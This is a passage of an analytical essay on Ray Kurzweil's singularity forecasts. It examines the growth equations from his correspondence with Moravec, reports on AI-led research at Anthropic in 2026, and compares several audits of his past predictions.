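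In a February 1999 email, Moravec objected that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better sorting method might halve the work, and a better circuit might double the number of logic gates in the same space. If so, computing power would grow exponentially with knowledge, and both would become infinite at a definite date. The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. But Kurzweil found that his own model also reaches infinity at a definite date if spending rises in step with knowledge.

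Three equations from the correspondence show that a small change in the equation for growth can determine whether computing power stays finite or becomes infinite. In each, x is the level of computing power, which starts at 1 when t = 0, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows.

| Equation | Solution | Value at t = 5 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x | e^t | 148 | Finite at every date |
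| dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) | exp(e^t − 1) | About 10^64 | Finite at every date |
| dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with n = 100 | (n/(n − t))^n | 169 | Infinite at t = 100 |

The first equation gives ordinary exponential growth. The second gives the double exponential that Kurzweil derives from rising spending, because 1 + ln x equals e^t along this curve. The curve rises steeply so early only because all the constants here are 1.

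In the third equation, the percentage growth rate rises with the nth root of x. With n = 100, that rate doubles only after x has grown about 10^30-fold, so the curve starts very close to the plain exponential. At t = 5 it is 14 percent above the exponential, at t = 50 it is more than 200 million times higher, and at t = 100 it is infinite. A larger n delays the blow-up and brings the curve closer to e^t, which is its limit and has no singularity.

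Moravec and Kurzweil both accept that no one can tell the blow-up case from that limit using past data. Similarly, Kurzweil's rounded doubling times for the twentieth century, which fall from three years to two and then to one, fit both a blow-up and growth that never blows up. If the doubling time loses one year every half-century, it reaches zero around 2050, which is a finite-time blow-up. Under the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to the machines themselves, the doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, and never reaches zero.

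Kurzweil told More it was interesting "how easily the formulas can produce a mathematical singularity". He found an infinite result difficult to imagine, so he assumed that the formulas stop just short of it. Physical limits would keep any real quantity finite, but they would not ensure that it grew on his schedule. If Moravec is right, many of the events Kurzweil spreads over the rest of the century could follow soon after machines take over research.

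Yudkowsky (2002) pressed the same point in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He was not satisfied with Kurzweil's answer in the chat about the gap between 2029 and the 2040s. At a conference, he also asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil said this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil calls the singularity is "the ordinary progress of technology", promoted under Vinge's term. In Kurzweil's world, he wrote, technological progress produces superhuman minds, which then affect that progress only as earlier inventions did.

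The charge is fair to Kurzweil's mathematics but too strong as a description of everything he wrote. In *The Six Epochs* he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. But in his equations computers add to knowledge in the same way in 1950 as in 2040, so nothing changes when machines replace human researchers. His fitted curve has price-performance doubling about every ten months in 2029 and every eight months in 2045. If the speed of thought were the only limit on chip design, researchers who thought a thousand times faster would cut the ten-month doubling time to about seven hours.

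Kurzweil could answer that each doubling is harder than the last, or that factories and experiments take time however fast the researchers think. Either would slow growth below Moravec's pace. But growth would stay on the curve only if these obstacles almost exactly cancelled the gain from faster minds, and the equations give no reason to expect that.

In a 1998 message, Hanson gave evidence against assuming that faster thinking means faster progress. He pointed out that growth sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers then became vastly faster over a century in which growth hardly sped up. The second observation is weak evidence against Moravec, because the computers of that century did calculations for human researchers and did not direct the research.

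### Early evidence from AI companies

AI systems have begun to direct some research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

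Moravec's condition is therefore partly met at one company, where the share of work that machines lead rose quickly. But that share doesn't measure the speed of progress. If Claude's 26 percent took no time, the remaining 74 percent went at its old pace, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

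Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. An AI's ratings of its own role are weak evidence without an outside check.

A trend in what AI systems can do comes closer to measuring speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Moravec would expect this kind of acceleration, but more spending on chips and researchers could also produce it.

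METR also examined the question inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers remain significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. Even a clear answer about AI models would not settle the matter for Kurzweil's curve, which tracks the price of computing and so depends on how fast people or machines can design chips and build the factories to make them.

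## What the audits of Kurzweil's predictions found

Nobody can yet check Kurzweil's forecasts for 2045 and after, but the dates he set for many of his earlier predictions have passed. Most of these predictions come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil has put his own accuracy as high as 94 percent, while one outside judge put it at 7 percent. Much of the gap comes from how each judge divided the text into predictions and scored those that were late or only partly right.

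### Kurzweil's own count

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided his predictions for 2009 into 147 statements and rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a couple of years. He thought the extra time was fair because he had made the forecasts by decade.

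Many of the verdicts depend on a generous reading. Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and his evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. He called that essentially correct, although the in-service drone he cited has a 4.5-foot wingspan and the bird-sized ones were still in development. He was stricter about medicine, giving himself only partial credit for predicting that diagnosis would "almost always" involve an expert system, because such systems were merely common.

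The science journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), complained that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are nearly impossible to prove wrong. His main example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." This was false if taken literally, but if it meant that small devices would do much of a computer's work, it was already true when he said it, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

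Rennie also caught Kurzweil switching between loose and literal readings of his own predictions. Kurzweil called it myopic to read his words too narrowly, but he defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that he had never said they would be common.

Rennie was judging an earlier count, because Kurzweil had not yet released the full analysis. In that count, Kurzweil found 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 102 of them (94.4 percent) correct or essentially correct. Kurzweil's two scores for the book, produced within the same year, were eight points apart.

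Kurzweil fairly complained that critics tended to list a handful of failures and ignore everything else. One blogger had picked out just seven. The remedy is to have someone other than Kurzweil score every prediction.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized such an audit in 2013. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of the nine people who took part, one rated every statement, but most rated fewer than half. Of all their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, judged the same statements more harshly, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

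In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. He sent them out in random order, and 34 volunteers returned ratings, 24 of them for the full list. He told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic, to use their own understanding of the words when a statement was ambiguous, and to ignore how bold or trivial a prediction was. Of the 3,078 ratings, about 12 percent were true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false, and slightly more than half false.

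### How Luu arrived at 7 percent

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, graded Kurzweil's predictions on his own in 2022. He used a list from Wikipedia because Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, had cited it in support of the 86 percent figure. Luu left out predictions too vague to grade and counted near misses as misses. If a prediction had several parts, all of them had to be right. Four of the 59 predictions he graded passed. Counting three doubtful cases as correct would have made the result 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

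The all-or-nothing rule probably explains much of the difference between Luu's results and Armstrong's. Another reader rescored some of the predictions in Armstrong's audit, requiring every part to be right, and found 10 to 20 percent correct where Armstrong had found at least 50 percent. Luu's list is also weighted heavily toward predictions for 2019, which did worse with Armstrong's volunteers too. And Luu sometimes looked past a prediction's literal words, as Kurzweil does, but in order to mark it wrong. Kurzweil had said that computers making their own art and music would emerge in every field by 2019, and Luu rejected this as perhaps technically true but not close to what Kurzweil had in mind.

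| Audit | Judges | Predictions | Late or partly right | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | Himself | 147 for 2009 | Full credit if expected within a couple of years | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong, 2013 | Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Weakly true or weakly false | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Weakly true or weakly false | 30% | 57% |
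| Armstrong, 2020 | 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | Weakly true or weakly false | 24% | About two-thirds |
| Luu, 2022 | Himself | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | No credit | 7% | 93% |

Luu thinks even Armstrong's figures overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements about 2019, and only three averages rounded to "true". But only 32 rounded to "false", although about half of all the ratings were "false". An average rounds to "true" or "false" only when nearly all the judges agree, so Luu's calculation measures agreement among the judges as well as Kurzweil's accuracy.

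### The same predictions under different rules

One of Kurzweil's predictions could be scored anywhere from zero to full marks, even though the facts are hardly in dispute. He predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He rated this essentially correct, pointing to wrist computers and to an iPod not much larger than a credit card. Luu rated it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. A judge who split it into four predictions, one for each size, could give Kurzweil one or two out of four. A judge using Armstrong's scale could defend either "weakly true" or "weakly false".

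Kurzweil also predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because both parts had to be true. The part about neural networks was right, and it was a bold prediction in 1999.

In the same book, Kurzweil predicted a life expectancy above one hundred by 2019. No reasonable scoring rule would count this as correct. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that life expectancy is "now pushing 80", so extending the deadline by two or even ten years would not be enough. Luu's 7 percent figure does not account for this failure because the Wikipedia list did not include it.

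### Which predictions failed

Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. The few predictions Luu passed include talking to computers and better machine translation. The failures include carbon nanotubes as the main material for computer circuits by 2019, the end of spinning hard drives, and virtual reality with a fully convincing sense of touch. Armstrong's assessors agreed unanimously on only five of the statements about 2019, and rated all five false. The predictions about virtual reality lowered the score especially.

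The software often came late. In 1990 Kurzweil expected translating telephones in the early 2000s. Luu considered them basically hopeless as of 2010 and, as of 2022, only good enough to help a tourist.

The pattern by subject is loose, though. One reader searched the 2019 ratings statistically for groups of predictions whose ratings rose and fell together, and the strongest factor explained only 14 percent of the variation. Some predictions also failed for reasons that had little to do with technology. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. People could have done this years earlier but mostly did not want to, and they switched when the pandemic forced them to in 2020. Kurzweil based his forecasts on the price of computing, which does little to predict when people will change their habits.

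Kurzweil's predictions did much worse over twenty years than over ten. The share of ratings that were true or weakly true fell from 42 percent for 2009 to 24 percent for 2019. The judges and statements were different, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop counts against the hope that long-run trends would outweigh short-run noise.

Kurzweil may be right about what will happen and wrong only about when. Armstrong suggested scoring the predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case they are ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil thinks. The same errors in Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 would move the date to 2055 or 2085. The later scores will need careful interpretation. Many of the predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any forecaster's score would rise with time.

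### Whether a low score can still beat chance

Armstrong defended Kurzweil's record even at 30 percent accuracy. He argued that someone who made up specific claims about life ten years ahead would get nearly all of them wrong, whereas someone guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half right. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself, and suspected that most people's predictions in 1999 would have been much worse.

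That is probably true of random claims, but nobody knows the chance rate, and some of the predictions were easy. Kurzweil forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel by 2009 and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed forecast received half credit. IEEE Spectrum raised a similar doubt about his best-known success, the 1990 prediction that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and databases over a network. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

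Kurzweil's score is more fairly compared with those of other forecasters, several of whom Luu graded under the same strict rules. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, so Kurzweil's 7 percent is ordinary for the profession. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about 50 percent, but on only nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years and in his own field. Luu also argued that boldness does not excuse Kurzweil's misses, because his hits were mostly safe predictions, such as continued economic growth. But counting all predictions equally can also underrate a forecaster, since one correct forecast of something momentous could matter more than fifty about gadgets.

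### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is the best candidate for such a success. By his own account, several hundred AI experts discussed it at Stanford in 2000, and about 80 percent agreed that machines would reach that level but expected it to take a hundred years. In September 2026, ma.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* described him as still expecting it by about 2029.

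Whether he is right will depend partly on what counts as human-level AI. In an October 2024 interview, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he means AI that equals or beats any human at anything a human can do. AI has not reached that standard. In August 2026, for example, Claude did none of Anthropic's AI research fully on its own. Still, three years remain, and his forecast now looks plausible, although most experts once thought human-level AI was a century away.

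His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a narrower test. Kapor bet that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must convince human judges in conversation that it is a person. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules of the bet, which the Long Now Foundation administers. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity.

In 2014 some people announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil did not accept this, though it would have helped his case, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

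The bet appears to be unsettled in late 2026, but forecasters favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, the site's forecast was an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules, based on 525 forecasters.

Kurzweil has asked what people should conclude if a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win their bet, but Kurzweil says his own vision would be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. He has a point, since four years is a small error in a forecast made some thirty years ahead. His mistake about how AI would be built may matter more than such a delay, because he expected it to come from copying the brain, and it did not.

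### Longevity

Kurzweil has been less consistent about ageing. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. After that point, which researchers call longevity escape velocity, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and in March 2025 he put it at around 2032. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, presents 2032 as a bold new prediction, but Kurzweil had given that date more than a year earlier.

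The predicted wait for the goal rose from ten years in 2001 to thirteen in 2016, then fell to seven in 2025, so the predicted date has not always slipped as fast as time has passed.

In 2001 Kurzweil said life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, but Luu found that it was growing by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. In 2025 Kurzweil said that people who look after their health can get back as much as four months a year. Kurzweil's two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they show no sign of the acceleration he predicted. The four months would have to triple by 2032 for his forecast to come true.

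Gefen reports that researchers are testing ways to repair damaged cells and are using AI to find targets for new drugs. But most of this work is still in cells, animals or early human trials, and much of it concerns particular diseases rather than ageing as a whole. The present rate therefore looks unlikely to triple by 2032.

The new claim will also be harder to check than the old one, because it covers only diligent people, whom ordinary life-expectancy statistics do not separate out. Those statistics are enough to check whether life expectancy passed one hundred in 2019. Kurzweil's 1999 book also predicted a life expectancy of 120 by 2029, which would require an increase of about forty years in the next three.

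### Forecasts nobody has tested

No audit has tested a forecast about the world after 2045, and none can for almost two decades. Armstrong's volunteers judged predictions made ten and twenty years ahead. Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts looked forty years ahead to the singularity and more than ninety to the civilization of 2099. His figure of 10^60 cps for that civilization gives a judge a number and a date to check. His promise that superior minds will serve unenhanced people would be as open to argument as his prediction about ring-sized computers was. In the October 2024 interview he said that the change by 2045 will be so remarkable "that we can't really say what it will be like."

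Every prediction in these audits also concerned a world that ordinary people still ran. Vinge claimed that forecasting fails once greater-than-human minds exist, so no score for 2009 and 2019 could prove or refute his claim. The first test could come well before 2045. If machines pass human intelligence around 2029, as Kurzweil expects, his predictions for the 2030s, including that people will connect their brains to the cloud, will be the first that anyone can score after Vinge's singularity.
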